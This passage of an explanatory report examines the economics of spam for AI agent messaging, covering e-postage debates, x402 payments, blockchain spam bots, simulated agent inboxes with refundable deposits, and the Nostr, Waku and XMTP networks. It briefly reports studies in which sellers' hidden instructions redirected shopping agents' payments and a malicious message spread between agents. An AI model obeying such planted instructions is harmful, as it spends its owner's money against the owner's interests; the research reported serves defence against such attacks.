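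The plan also had defenders. The technology commentator Esther Dyson supported it in the *New York Times*, and the Center for Democracy and Technology gave it cautious approval. eWeek's *Goodmail Is a Much Misunderstood Solution* said that recipients paid nothing and that Goodmail checked senders' practices as well as charging them. A year later, eWeek's *Goodmail, One Year Later* reported a concern that AOL would come to depend on the fees as its subscription income fell. The article gave this concern less weight because much of what senders were buying was the visible mark.

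The objection to AOL's incentives is strong. A provider that sells a way past its filter earns more if the filter loses legitimate mail, and the people whose mail it loses may never find out. Whether AOL would have acted on this incentive is unknown. An agent that sets its own deposit doesn't have this conflict of interest, because it bears the loss if it misses good messages. But a host that filters its agents' mail and takes a share of the deposits would have much the same conflict as AOL.

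Too few senders wanted Goodmail's service. Word to the Wise's *Goodmail shutting down* (2011) reports that companies that sent email for others struggled to persuade customers to use it even when it was free. Yahoo ended its contract because it could offer the same features itself, according to MediaPost's *Yahoo Ended Goodmail Systems Deal Early This Year*. Netimperative reports that Goodmail shut down on 8 February 2011 after takeover talks collapsed.

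Goodmail charged a quarter of a cent per message, which equals the assumed cost of having an agent read one. That price would have made Storm's campaign unprofitable if the operators had paid it with their own money. But AOL still accepted unpaid mail, so Goodmail was never a test of whether compulsory postage would work.

### Levine's case against e-postage

The email specialist John Levine has argued against electronic postage since writing a white paper about it in 2003. His first objection is the number of transactions it would require. A recipient has to check each stamp with the issuer, because even a stamp with a valid signature may already have been spent. In *the e-postage argument*, Levine (2004) judged the Visa and Mastercard systems too small and too expensive for this by several orders of magnitude.

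Levine (2005), in *How much money is there in e-postage?*, drew up a rough daily budget for a stamp bank. Of 100 billion emails a day, 80 billion are spam with no valid postage and ten billion come from known senders. The remaining ten billion need a stamp, which at a penny each brings in $100 million. The bank gets 10% of that, or $10 million. Levine concluded that to break even, the bank would have to handle each valid stamp for a tenth of a cent and each fake for a hundredth of a cent. But at those rates, ten billion valid stamps and 80 billion fakes would cost $18 million, so the budget is even tighter than Levine said.

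Ordinary payment systems are designed for occasional fraud, but most attempts to pay email postage would use fake stamps. Levine compared this to running a shop where 90% of the coins are counterfeit.

Paid postage also needs someone to run the bank that handles the payments. If internet providers collected the postage, thousands of them would have to pay each other, pursue those that didn't pay and send tiny sums abroad. Levine (2008), in *Attention Bonds*, considers having many banks instead. A dishonest bank could confirm that its customers' bonds were good and never pay out, so recipients would need to know which banks to trust. A central registry could tell them, but Levine thought it would be a chokepoint.

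Real money would also attract new kinds of fraud. Criminals could persuade people to write to them, then keep the deposits. In an agent network, someone could publish thousands of cards for plumbers that don't exist. If half the plumbers in the earlier example were fake and kept their ten cents, the agent would lose at least $5 on its hundred requests. Loder and colleagues describe a milder version, in which real recipients pretend to be interested in a subject to collect deposits.

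Postage would lead to disputes. If criminals hijacked someone's computer and used its stamps to send spam, the owner would refuse to pay a bill for hundreds of dollars. The internet provider would then annoy either its customer, by insisting on payment, or other providers, by not paying them. Rules and tribunals could settle such cases, but Levine saw no reason to think the result would be cheaper or less unpleasant than spam.

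Levine had other objections too:

- A deposit of two dollars is trivial to an American, but a large part of a week's spare money for someone in a Ghanaian internet café, who may not have a bank account.
- Postage needs reliable sender authentication so that money goes to the right people, but with reliable authentication, reputation systems can deal with spam more directly.
- Postal systems have charged to cover the cost of delivery, not to discourage people from writing.
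- People prefer free messaging. Levine (2025) recalls that paid services such as MCI Mail died because internet mail was free and worked just as well.

Levine also cites Vanquish, a company with a patent on refundable email postage, an idea he dates to 1997. In an exchange with Barry Shein, the founder of an internet provider, Levine calls Vanquish "a complete failure".

### The replies, from 2004 to 2025

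Shein had been defending the general idea of e-postage for years. In *the e-postage argument*, a point-by-point answer to Levine, Shein (2004) suggested that a service company could calculate what internet providers owed each other, and that the others could refuse mail from any provider that didn't pay. On hijacked computers, Shein pointed out that telephone companies already dealt with customers who had run up huge bills by accident. Shein's main complaint was that Levine had chosen a bad design to argue against.

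mathew (2009), in *About that e-postage draft*, made a similar point about volume. Levine had compared the postage that eBay sellers bought online with the needs of all email, a gap of four orders of magnitude. The reply was that nobody had proposed a single vendor, or a system that could handle all the world's email on its first day.

The argument resumed in 2025 on the mailing list of NANOG, a group for people who run networks in North America. Shein (2025), in *SPF/DKIM/DMARC et.al*, again called the white paper a straw man and argued that professional spammers each need to send about a billion messages a day, so a cost that severely limited them could put them out of business. Levine replied that some of the spam he received came from throwaway accounts sending perhaps a thousand messages at a time.

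On this point Levine's description fits agents better. A charge that only affected billion-message operations would have left every iLands agent alone.

Other participants took up different parts of the problem:

- Lear (2025), in *SPF/DKIM/DMARC et.al*, thought that charging people whose insecure computers sent spam might give them a reason to fix them. But receivers would have to agree on charges without breaking competition law or harming access, and European telephone companies were already making a controversial demand for "sender pays" rules.
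- Petach (2025) wanted each receiving server to make senders wait, with no central authority to set the price. Petach objected when Levine cited Dwork and Naor's proposal, because that one did have such an authority.
- Marc (2025) defended looking at real financial costs, since old ideas sometimes become feasible, but asked how Shein's idea differed from earlier ones.

Shein answered that the idea was not yet a specific proposal, only a call to attack spammers' finances instead of building another filter. That makes it hard to refute, but leaves open the practical questions Levine asked in a message that Shein (2025) quotes: who would issue the postage, who would collect it, who would pay for checking it and who would settle claims after a break-in.

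Loder and colleagues' design resolves some of these questions. Deposits apply only to first messages, which reduces the number of transactions. The recipient makes the final decision on whether to keep the deposit, so no tribunal has to judge whether a message was spam. An owner can limit the loss from a break-in by putting only $10 in the agent's wallet. A system for agents could also start small, because a recipient could demand a deposit through an A2A extension without waiting for everyone else to adopt it.

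E-postage lacked a bank that strangers' software could use cheaply. Bitcoin did not change Levine's mind about e-postage, and in *e-postage still doesn't work, why IPv6 isn't ready for prime time* (2014), Levine wrote that "the bank problem is only one of many problems with e-postage". In *History of the Economics of the Internet?* (July 2026), Levine said that some of the white paper's numbers needed a few more zeros but that not much else had changed.

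### Paying for a web request with x402

Software can now pay strangers in a way that was impractical in 2003. The web has long had an error code, 402, that means "Payment Required", but no common way to make the payment. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase released x402, a protocol that uses the code to request payment in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. It works in five steps:

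1. An agent sends a request to a server.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price, the tokens it accepts and an address for the money.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for that amount, and the agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. The server checks the authorisation and has the payment recorded on a blockchain, usually through a company called a facilitator.
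5. The server answers the request.

The agent doesn't need a credit card or an account with the server. If the request is a message to another agent, the payment is postage. The recipient could make it a refundable deposit by returning the money in a second payment, but the sender would have to trust the recipient to do so.

*Agent-OSI* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 402 system in which a program on the blockchain can hold the money. In the prototype, one agent asks another for a picture and gets a signed quote with a price, an expiry time and a single-use number. The buyer locks the money in the program and sends back a receipt. The seller checks the receipt, makes the picture and gets paid on completion or after a period for disputes. An attention bond could work similarly, except that the money would return to the sender after a deadline unless the recipient claimed it.

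The number in the quote ties each receipt to one request, so a sender can't use the same receipt twice. This prevents the double spending that worried Levine, but the recipient still has to reject fake receipts. Xu and colleagues found that handling negotiation and delivery outside the blockchain cut blockchain costs by about 51% per session compared with a standard design. Waiting for the blockchain often took less time than generating the picture. But they used a local test network, so they couldn't measure what happens when thousands of strangers compete to use the blockchain.

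Transfer fees matter because the sums are small. Suppose each transfer costs 0.1 cents, an illustrative figure that matches the most Levine's bank could spend on a valid stamp. Sending a deposit to the recipient and back then costs 0.2 cents, slightly less than having a model read the message. The agent looking for a plumber would pay up to 20 cents in fees for its hundred requests, on top of the 50 cents it expects to lose. If postage were 0.25 cents, the fee would take 40% of the payment.

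Agents could save on fees by keeping a balance with an intermediary, which would add up many small payments and settle them together. The intermediary would then be acting as a bank, and it could refuse customers or fail to pay.

Even without such balances, x402 payments depend on several parties. A facilitator can refuse to handle a payment, though a recipient may use another one or run its own blockchain software. The issuers of the main stablecoins can freeze tokens at particular addresses. Coinbase runs the system that puts transactions in order on Base, a blockchain network that x402 payments can use. If nearly all agents accepted one token through one facilitator, the token's issuer or the facilitator could stop a sender from reaching them. Recipients can reduce this risk by accepting several kinds of payment, or proof-of-work stamps from senders who can't pay.

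### What minimum fees did to spam on blockchains

Blockchains already charge automated senders for every transaction, so they provide evidence of how bots react to a minimum price. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) studies bots on Base and Arbitrum, two networks built on top of Ethereum to make transactions cheaper. The bots try to profit from price differences between exchanges or from loans that have become unsafe. They send large numbers of transactions that check for an opportunity when the network runs them, instead of finding one before sending.

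Only 6–12% of these attempts end in a trade. In the first quarter of 2025, they accounted for more than half of the computation but less than a quarter of the fees on both Base and Optimism, a similar network. Wang and colleagues report how the use of gas, the unit of computation, changed on Base when the operator altered capacity or price.

| Change on Base | Gas used by spam | Gas used by other transactions |
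|---|---|---|
| Costs fell and capacity grew, March 2024 to June 2025 | 184 times as much | 11.4 times as much |
| Operator cut the capacity target from 70 million to 50 million gas, June 2025 | down 34% | down 24% |
| Operator raised the minimum fee several times, October 2025 to February 2026 | down 28% | not reported |

In their model, a minimum fee reduces spam without ending it, because anyone can run a bot and new ones join until the average attempt earns only enough to pay its fee. Suppose the opportunities on a network are worth $1,000 a day. At one cent per attempt, bots can make about 100,000 attempts before they start losing money as a group. Doubling the fee cuts this to about 50,000. To stop all the bots, the fee would have to exceed what a lone bot could expect to earn.

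The 28% fall fits this model, but Wang and colleagues say other causes may have contributed. There was no comparable network where fees stayed the same, and the value of the opportunities may also have changed. The result is still evidence that a small charge does not always eliminate automated spam, because these bots were already paying for every transaction and kept going even though about nine in ten attempts came to nothing.

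Agents that send messages will probably respond similarly. If one message in a hundred earns $20, senders can afford postage of up to 20 cents a message, however many recipients they annoy. A minimum charge removes the least profitable messages, which aren't always the least welcome. Refundable deposits can do better because senders whom recipients like pay less than others. The blockchain bots get no refund for harmless behaviour, so the study provides little evidence about how well refunds would work.

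Spam bots took up about half of the capacity that Base added through early 2025. Wang and colleagues recommend that networks stop adding capacity slightly before every genuine transaction fits, because spam fills a growing share of each further addition. For an agent, this would mean limiting how much unsolicited mail it reads, even if it misses a few good messages. Charging more for an earlier place in the queue can also reduce spam, although in an inbox it would favour senders with money.

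By February 2026, spam on Base still used 355 billion gas a day. If a token transfer takes about 70,000 gas, the same capacity could carry five million payments a day. That is ten times what PayPal handled in 2008, and it could cover the deposits of a young agent network. But it is only a hundredth of what Levine thought email would need if one message in a hundred carried a bond.

The higher fees on Base also went to the network's operator and gave nothing directly to other services that had to process the transactions. Etherscan, which lets people search blockchain records, and several similar services announced that they would end free automated access to Base data because processing so many transactions was expensive. Deposits for agent messages avoid this problem if they go to the recipient, who pays to read the messages. Each recipient can then set its own minimum deposit instead of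 waiting for an operator to choose one for everybody.

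## Deposits tested in simulated agent inboxes

In October 2026, *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues) tested refundable deposits in simulated societies of up to 16,000 agents. Requests with a deposit got through a flood of spam that blocked all other requests, but only when the spammers didn't pay deposits too.

### How the simulated inbox works

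A simple agent puts every message into its model's context, the text the model can take in at once, as soon as the message arrives. When the context is full, the oldest messages drop out. Sreedhar and colleagues call this "push". In their alternative, "pull", messages wait outside the context until the agent decides to read them:

1. Fixed rules about senders and categories reject some messages without calling the model. The rest join a queue.
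2. The recipient sets a deposit. Messages that carry it move ahead of those that don't.
3. The agent reads a limited number of messages at each step.
4. The model decides whether and how to reply. The sender gets the deposit back if the agent reads and answers the message, and otherwise loses it.
5. The context holds a limited number of tokens, so a memory rule chooses what to keep.

An attention bond scheme deletes a stranger's first message if it has no deposit. In the tested scheme, a message without a deposit stays in the queue and the agent may still read it on a quiet day, so a newcomer may pay nothing. But a sender can lose its deposit because the agent was too busy to read the message.

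The memory limit can cause errors even without spam. In one test, an agent organised 20 meetings at once and forgot the oldest messages when its memory was full. After that, 97% of the meeting times it proposed were ones that somebody had already rejected. This fell to about 11% when the agent had the whole history in its context, but each decision then took 10.5 times as many tokens as when it read only the relevant conversation. Spam that an agent reads and keeps would use up the same memory.

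### Finding ten agents among thousands

In the main test of deposits, one agent has to find ten others that share a private interest. The society contains 24 such agents, and the searching agent uses a directory of topics, a matcher that already has their identities, or a search that gradually widens. Every agent receives so much spam that one reading messages in arrival order never reaches the request before it expires. Sreedhar and colleagues chose this level of spam on purpose, so the score of zero for arrival order is not a finding.

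When recipients read messages with deposits first, the directory and the matcher found about 60% of the 24 agents in societies of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 members. Size made little difference because each agent's traffic stayed about the same. The widening search did worse in large societies because it contacts at most 1,000 agents.

Sixty per cent of 24 is about 14, more than the ten needed, yet only about half of the societies formed a group, so results probably varied a lot between societies. Agents with identical information share one answer from the model, so a run with 16,000 agents makes only 6 to 23 model calls, and a single wrong answer can affect many agents. The large societies are therefore a good test of how traffic affects an inbox, but not of thousands of independent decisions.

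Only the genuine requests carried deposits in these runs, so a deposit identified them perfectly. Any mark that spammers couldn't copy, even a free one, would have worked equally well. The 60% shows what a recipient gains if deposits separate good messages from bad, but the runs didn't test whether deposits would do so.

### When only some agents use deposits

Another test used a real 1,005-member network of email contacts. The agent either writes to the best matches in a directory (a direct search) or writes to four contacts, each of which can pass the request to two more, for up to four or five steps (a forwarded search). Some agents read messages with deposits first, while the rest read in arrival order and miss every request.

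The table shows how many matching agents each search found, as a share of the number found when all agents used deposits. The last column is a rough prediction based on the average of 3.7 inboxes that a forwarded request passed through. If a fraction *f* of agents would read the request, its chance of getting through is about *f* to the power of 3.7.

| Agents using deposits | Direct search | Forwarded search | Predicted for forwarded search |
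|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 22% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 42% | 5% | 8% |
| 75% | 73% | 28% | 34% |

When agents contact each other directly, the benefit of deposits grows roughly in line with adoption. A plumber's agent that asks for deposits can therefore find genuine requests in a flood even if no other plumber's agent asks for them. This makes deposits easier to introduce than Hashcash was, provided that senders' software can pay. A network that passes requests from agent to agent would need nearly everyone to use deposits, and might end up relying on whoever wrote the default settings.

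### Spammers who pay

Sreedhar and colleagues also tested a spammer that put up deposits. It gained nothing by putting up half the required amount. When it put up the full amount, the queue was ordered only by arrival, which under heavy spam means that no genuine request gets through. The agents read no genuine requests at all when the spammer put up double the required amount.

This result matters more for an open network than the 60% does, because anyone can pay. It shows that deposits don't work for ordering the queue once spammers pay. The test doesn't show how many spammers the cost would deter, because the simulated spammer never had to decide whether paying was worthwhile.

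If an agent reads 1,000 messages a day and asks for a ten-cent deposit on each, an attacker could fill its whole day with 1,000 messages carrying 20 cents each, or $200 in total. Against a plumber whose agent reads 50 messages a day, the attack would take only $10, which a rival might be willing to pay to keep away customers worth $200 each. If the agent answered every message with a polite refusal, the study's refund rule would return the rival's money. Recipients would do better to keep the deposit on an unwelcome message whether or not they reply.

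Two other changes would make the attack harder. First, the agent could choose at random among all messages with a deposit of at least ten cents, so that a larger deposit gave no advantage. To block all but about ten of 100 genuine messages a day, the attacker would then have to send 9,900 of its own, with $990 in deposits.

Second, the agent could use the deposits it keeps to pay for more reading. At the quarter of a cent per message assumed earlier, reading all 10,000 messages would cost $25, while the attacker would risk losing $990. The simulated agents couldn't do this because their reading limit was fixed. The attack is more serious where a person has to read the messages or the agent can't process more in time.

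Neither change has been tested. The study's agents never adapt their rules, its two tasks are scheduling meetings and forming groups, and all its main results come from OpenAI's models.

### Could a cheap model read everything?

Recipients might not need postage if they could afford to have their agents read every message and ignore the bad ones. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% price cut for its smallest GPT-5.6 model, Luna, to $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. Terra, the model in most of the inbox tests, costs ten times as much. With the message lengths assumed earlier, Luna could read 10,000 messages for $5.20 and Terra for $52. Many businesses could afford to process that many messages every day.

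However, cheap reading doesn't deter senders, and a flood of a million messages would cost $520 to read even with Luna. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) predicts that agents will make communication cheaper but cause congestion. A message can also cost far more than one reading. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a malicious message that spread between agents and used more than 100 model calls, which the agents' owners paid for.

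Sreedhar and colleagues compared rules for choosing which of 32 messages to read. Only one message was relevant, and the table shows how often each rule found it.

| Reading rule | 4 messages read | 8 read | 16 read | Tokens per decision with 4 read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 9% | 21% | 53% | 500 |
| Closest match to the agent's interests | 49% | 53% | 81% | 410 |
| Deposits first | 39% | 92% | 100% | 434 |
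| The model chooses | 77% | 79% | 96% | 1,177 |

With only four reads, letting the model choose was clearly the best rule. But it used nearly five times the 249 tokens needed by perfect retrieval, which goes straight to the right message. It also used more tokens than reading all 32 messages, which took 740 and gave the right answer equally often, 93% of the time. An agent with only a few dozen short messages may as well read them all.

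Choosing which messages to read would save money if the messages were long. At 500 tokens each, all 32 messages contain 16,000 tokens, while the four chosen ones contain 2,000. The model in the test chose based on one line about each message. If senders write those lines, spammers can make them misleading, and if the recipient's model writes them, it has to read all the messages first. The study didn't test messages designed to fool the model.

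Eight irrelevant messages also carried deposits in this test. If the agent picked at random among the nine paid messages, it would find the right one 44% of the time with four reads and 89% with eight, close to the 39% and 92% in the table. Deposits therefore worked well once the agent could read nearly all the paid messages. With 16 reads, the deposit method used 371 tokens, about a quarter of what the model needed to choose 16 messages itself.

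A filter can also reject messages the recipient would have wanted. In the email network, some agents sorted messages into folders and ignored those the model classified as junk. Under heavy spam, a direct search found only 21–26% as many matching agents as it would have with no reading limit, and a forwarded search found 4–10%. Searches still missed matching agents when there was no spam, because the model often classified genuine requests as junk. A deposit would give an honest sender a way to get around such mistakes.

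Some of these judgements depend on the recipient. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025), a test of language models on email, notes that a conference invitation may be spam to one person and useful to another. This favours having each recipient's own agent filter messages over using a single filter for everyone, because the agent can take its owner's interests into account.

The cheapest models may be the worst suited to reading every message. When Sreedhar and colleagues added 32 extra messages to the context, the accuracy of the small model GPT-5.4 mini fell from 93% to 77%, while larger models showed no comparable loss. Selecting eight messages recovered much of the lost accuracy and used less than half the tokens.

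### How agents treat the offers they read

An agent can read an offer and still make a bad decision about it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional. A customer gained only if an order included everything requested, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating, and gained more at a lower price.

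Customers did worse when their agents had more businesses to consider. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept a poor early offer. A limit on unsolicited offers might therefore improve decisions as well as save money.

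Some businesses in the market also tried to manipulate the customers' agents with false awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and hidden instructions often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. An owner who chooses a cheap model to save money on reading messages may lose more through deception, though today's cheap models may be harder to fool than those of 2025.

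The most consistent problem was that agents rushed to accept the first proposal they received. They chose it 60–100% of the time and almost never chose the third, which gave the fastest business an advantage of 10 to 30 times. Some agents never waited to compare proposals. These percentages don't measure how much this harmed customers, because taking the first proposal did no harm if the proposals were all alike. In a related test of search results, the businesses were identical apart from their position.

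Newer models seem better at comparing options side by side. In *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), 28 models chose between hotels. Five small ones picked the first hotel 88–100% of the time, while the more capable ones responded to price and quality. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of AI shopping agents, found a strong bias towards the first option.

Offers that arrive one after another are harder, because the agent has to decide when to stop looking. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes an AI seller that pursued only the buyer who opened highest, at $10.50. That buyer could pay up to $25.40, but a buyer it ignored could pay $40.11. After training, the seller tested all three buyers before settling on one, so training can reduce the bias. But in Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still often got their users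 a worse deal than they could have, even though they completed nearly every task.

If a larger deposit moves an offer to the front of the queue and the agent takes the first acceptable offer, deposits affect which offer it chooses as well as which it reads. A business could double its deposit, win the customer and get its money back because the agent had answered. To avoid this, the agent could use deposits only to decide which offers to read. It would collect those offers until a deadline, shuffle them and compare them all at once, without seeing how much each sender had deposited.

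## Networks with no operator: Nostr, Waku, XMTP and Lightning

Nostr, Waku, XMTP and Lightning are real networks where strangers choose their own software, unlike the simulated agents, which all followed the researchers' rules. Users of these networks send traffic through machines that other people own. Nostr lets each server set its own conditions, and Waku limits how often anonymous members who have put up money can send messages. XMTP charges a small fee and puts strangers' messages in a separate queue. Lightning carries payments rather than messages, but its developers face a similar problem and want each machine to keep private scores of its neighbours. No company controls all the traffic on Nostr or Lightning, but the developers of Waku and XMTP still hold some central powers, which they plan to give up or share.

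### Nostr: each relay sets its own conditions

Nostr is a protocol for public posts and private messages. A user's identity is a cryptographic key. The user's app signs each message with the key and uploads it to servers called relays, and other people's apps download messages from the relays they have chosen. Relays don't exchange messages, as *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024) explains, so two people can reply to each other only if they share a relay. A relay can block a user, but the user can move to another relay or use several at once.

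Spammers can move too, and a new key takes no effort to create. One response is *Proof of Work* (NIP-13), an optional part of the protocol. Every Nostr message is identified by a hash of its author, time, tags and text. The sender's app adds a number to the tags and keeps changing it until the hash begins with enough zero bits, much as in Hashcash. NIP-13's example has 36 zero bits, which would take about nine and a half hours to find at the speed Ormandy measured on a free cloud machine. Coracle's developer guide, *Proof of Work*, suggests that a relay might require 20 bits, or a second or two of computing, but warns that this is "not a substitute for moderation".

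The sender also states its target number of zero bits. A spammer who aims for 20 will reach 24 by luck about once in 16 messages. A relay that demands 24 can reject these messages because their stated target is only 20.

A Hashcash stamp is valid for only one recipient, but a Nostr stamp covers the whole message, however many people read it. A sender who mentions a hundred people in a message needs only one stamp, unless the relay or app limits mentions. This suits public posts, but it also means that sending unsolicited messages to groups takes very little computation. As with Hashcash, Bitcoin mining chips probably can't make these stamps, according to provoost, a developer who posts on Nostr.

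Some relays charge money instead, either once when a key joins or as a subscription. A spammer's cost per message then depends on how quickly the relay blocks the key. If a relay charges $5 to join, a spammer who sends 1,000 messages before being blocked pays half a cent per message, while one who sends only ten pays 50 cents per message. An honest user pays once and can stay for years. However, the relay keeps the fee and doesn't compensate the people who read the spam.

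Relays and apps can also accept messages only from accounts the user follows and accounts those contacts follow. If a user follows 200 accounts and each of those follows another 200, the filter lets in up to about 40,000 accounts without payment. A thousand fake accounts that follow one another don't get through, because none of the user's contacts follow them. A single careless contact can let a spammer in, so a stricter filter might require two or three contacts to follow the same account. An honest agent with no followers can't reach anyone who filters this way. A relay could accept such an agent's messages if they carry a payment or a stamp.

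Nobody can remove a sender from all of Nostr, but some relays matter more than others because apps usually suggest a few to new users. A sender rejected by those relays may share no relay with most of the people it wants to reach. If each recipient listens on several relays with different rules, the sender needs only one of them to accept it. Even so, a sender can't be sure of reaching anyone. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* quotes Nostr's creator as writing that "there are no guarantees of anything".

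### Waku: a limit on anonymous senders

Waku is a peer-to-peer messaging network from the developers of the chat app Status. Each machine, or node, passes messages on to its neighbours, so a flood uses bandwidth across the network. Waku also hides who sent each message, which makes it hard to count how many messages each person sends. Rate-limiting nullifiers (RLN) enforce a limit without identifying the sender. In the simplest version, each member may send one message per period:

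1. A new member's software picks a secret key, which is a large number. It sends a hash of the key and a stake to a contract, a program on a blockchain, which adds the hash to a public list of members.
2. In each period, the software hashes the key together with the period's number to get a slope. The key and the slope define a line, *y* = key + slope × *x*.
3. To send a message, the software hashes the text to get *x* and calculates *y*. It attaches this point to the message, along with a tag called a nullifier, which is a hash of the slope.
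4. It also attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the sender knows a key on the members' list and used it to calculate the point and the tag.
5. Each node checks the proof and looks for the tag among those it has already seen in that period. If the tag is new, the node passes the message on.

A second message in the same period has the same tag but a different point. Two points determine a line, so anyone who sees both messages can calculate the secret key.

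Suppose the key is 7 and the slope for this period is 3. The line is *y* = 7 + 3*x*. If the first message hashes to 2, the member reveals the point (2, 13). That doesn't identify the key, which could be 13 with a slope of 0, 11 with a slope of 1, 9 with a slope of 2, and so on. A second message in the same period that hashes to 5 reveals (5, 22). The slope must then be (22 − 13) ÷ (5 − 2) = 3, and the key must be 13 − 3 × 2 = 7.

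The slope changes in the next period, perhaps to 5. A message that hashes to 4 then produces the point (4, 27). Someone who combined this with (2, 13) would calculate the wrong key, −1. Messages from different periods therefore don't reveal the key. The real system uses enormous numbers and keeps only remainders after dividing by a large prime, so the size of *y* doesn't help anyone find the key either. If the same message arrives twice by different routes, both copies have the same point, so the second adds no new information.

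To allow a hundred messages per period, the software numbers them from 1 to 100 and uses a different slope for each number. The proof also shows that the number is within the limit, so a member can send a 101st message only by reusing a number, which exposes the key. Anyone with the key could then prove to the contract that the member broke the rule, and the member would lose its stake. *DTL* (2025), a paper on privacy for blockchain programs, describes a similar way to expose members who exceed a limit.

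The proof adds 384 bytes to each message, according to Waku's *RLN Key Benchmarks*. That is about a fifth of the size of the 500-token message assumed earlier. The developers tested it with 100 nodes and 10,000 registered memberships.

### What Waku's limit can and can't prevent

The strictness of the limit depends on its settings. Waku's simulator allows one message a second. *Rate Limit on 1:1 Messages*, a plan for the Status app, suggests a setting such as 100 messages every ten minutes, possibly with higher limits for people who pay more. At that setting, one member could send 14,400 messages a day, and a spammer with seven memberships could send 100,000. If each membership required a stake of, for example, $10, the spammer would lock up $70 and eventually get it all back, because no membership went over its limit.

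RLN therefore caps the total number of messages but doesn't penalize unwelcome ones. A network could lower the limit or raise the stake, but either change would also affect honest members. Anonymity makes it harder for recipients to help, because they can't tell whether two messages they disliked came from the same person. Senders who want to build a reputation can sign their messages, but a spammer has no reason to do so.

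Waku's developers agreed that newcomers need an easier way in. *Virtual offsite recommendations*, notes from a planning meeting in mid-2025, explains that registering costs almost nothing apart from the deposit, so without one an attacker could get unlimited memberships. But it says that a deposit creates "unacceptable friction for many use cases". The developers discussed several alternatives:

- People who hold enough Karma, a token that rewards contributions to the related Status Network, could register for free. Adding a deposit would raise their limit.
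- An app could register its users and pay for them.
- A member could register a friend.
- A newcomer could send messages through someone else's node without joining. Waku already offered this but didn't want it to become the default.

These methods rely on someone else's judgement instead of money. For example, an app that registers its users can refuse some of them. If Waku accepts memberships from many apps as well as from people who pay a deposit, someone refused by one app can still join through another or by paying the deposit.

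In *Rate-Limiting Nullifiers for Gasless Sequencer Admission in Ethereum Layer-2 Rollups* (2026), Şen, Tikhomirov and colleagues propose replacing transaction fees with RLN on networks built on top of Ethereum. They argue that low fees don't deter spam effectively. Their design is idealized, so it doesn't show how well a limit would work against real attackers.

At the time of the 2025 meeting, Waku kept its member list on Linea Sepolia, a test blockchain whose tokens aren't meant to have any value. According to the notes, the developers still had to reintroduce "slashing", the loss of a stake. Nodes could drop messages that exceeded the limit, but members lost no money for sending them. One membership covered all eight parts of the network, so a node had to watch every part to notice when someone exceeded the limit. With slashing, a single honest node that saw the excess messages could get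 the member removed everywhere.

s-tikhomirov, in *RLN on mainnet*, sets out the steps for moving to a contract that would hold real money. In March 2026, the task list of Logos, the wider project that includes Waku, still described adding RLN to its main messaging interface as future work.

The contract also has an owner who, according to Waku's *logos-delivery-rlnv2-contract*, can set the price of membership, the limit for each member and the total for the network, and can authorise a new version of the contract. The owner could keep newcomers out by raising the price sharply, or change the rules about who may join by replacing the contract. The developers planned to require several people to approve such changes, but that group would still hold the same powers.

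### Credentials that need an issuer

Anonymous rate-limited credentials can enforce a similar limit without a blockchain or a stake. A trusted issuer might check an applicant's phone number, then sign a credential that lets the holder create up to 100 single-use tokens a day. The holder attaches one to each message, with a proof that it comes from a valid credential. Not even the issuer can link the tokens to one another or to the holder. Recipients reject reused tokens, but a holder who reuses one loses no money and doesn't reveal a key.

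Engineers have proposed standards for such credentials at the IETF. They are simpler to use than RLN and can be free for honest newcomers. However, everyone has to trust the issuer not to give a spammer thousands of credentials, and the issuer decides who gets one.

*Spam Prevention Using zk-SNARKs for Anonymous Peer-to-Peer Content Sharing Systems* (Inselvini, 2021) begins with a central rate-limiter that is anonymous and resistant to censorship, then extends the design to a blockchain. Anonymity limits the operator's power, because an operator who can't see who is sending what can't block particular messages. But an issuer that checks identities can still refuse someone a credential. Recipients could accept credentials from several issuers, although a spammer with credentials from five issuers could then send 500 messages a day instead of 100.

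### XMTP: a fee for the network, a queue for strangers

XMTP carries encrypted messages for apps such as Coinbase Wallet and World, and for AI agents. It handled about two million new messages a day when its developers wrote *Decentralization Milestones*. One developer had built an agent on XMTP that could hire other agents, negotiate prices and pay them. When the developer asked how the agent could know which agents to trust, XMTP Labs, the company behind the network, admitted that it didn't have a good answer. It also said that how agents find one another was an unsolved problem.

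XMTP charges a flat fee for each message, a storage fee based on the message's size and how long the network keeps it, and a congestion fee when the network is busy. A typical message costs about $0.00005, or $5 for 100,000. The money goes mainly to node operators, and none of it goes to recipients. On the earlier assumptions, reading those 100,000 messages would cost the recipients $250, 50 times what the sender pays.

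Aranda and Molnar, who designed the fee system, say the fees should cover the nodes' costs and protect them from abuse, but be no higher than necessary. A payer deposits at least $10 in a contract, enough for about 200,000 typical messages, and can withdraw unspent money after 48 hours. The nodes track each payer's usage, and a majority of them must agree before the contract collects the money.

Each node sets its own congestion fee based on the number of messages it has handled in the past five minutes. The fee is zero below a target number and rises exponentially above it until the node reaches its maximum capacity. This protects the node, but it doesn't help a recipient whose inbox is flooded while the rest of the network is quiet. Sending 3,000 messages to one agent would cost 15 cents and might not trigger the congestion fee, while the agent would pay $7.50 to read them.

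XMTP limits each client to 3,000 messages in any five minutes, according to *Observe rate limits*. At that rate, one client could send 100,000 messages in less than three hours, and a sender can run more than one client.

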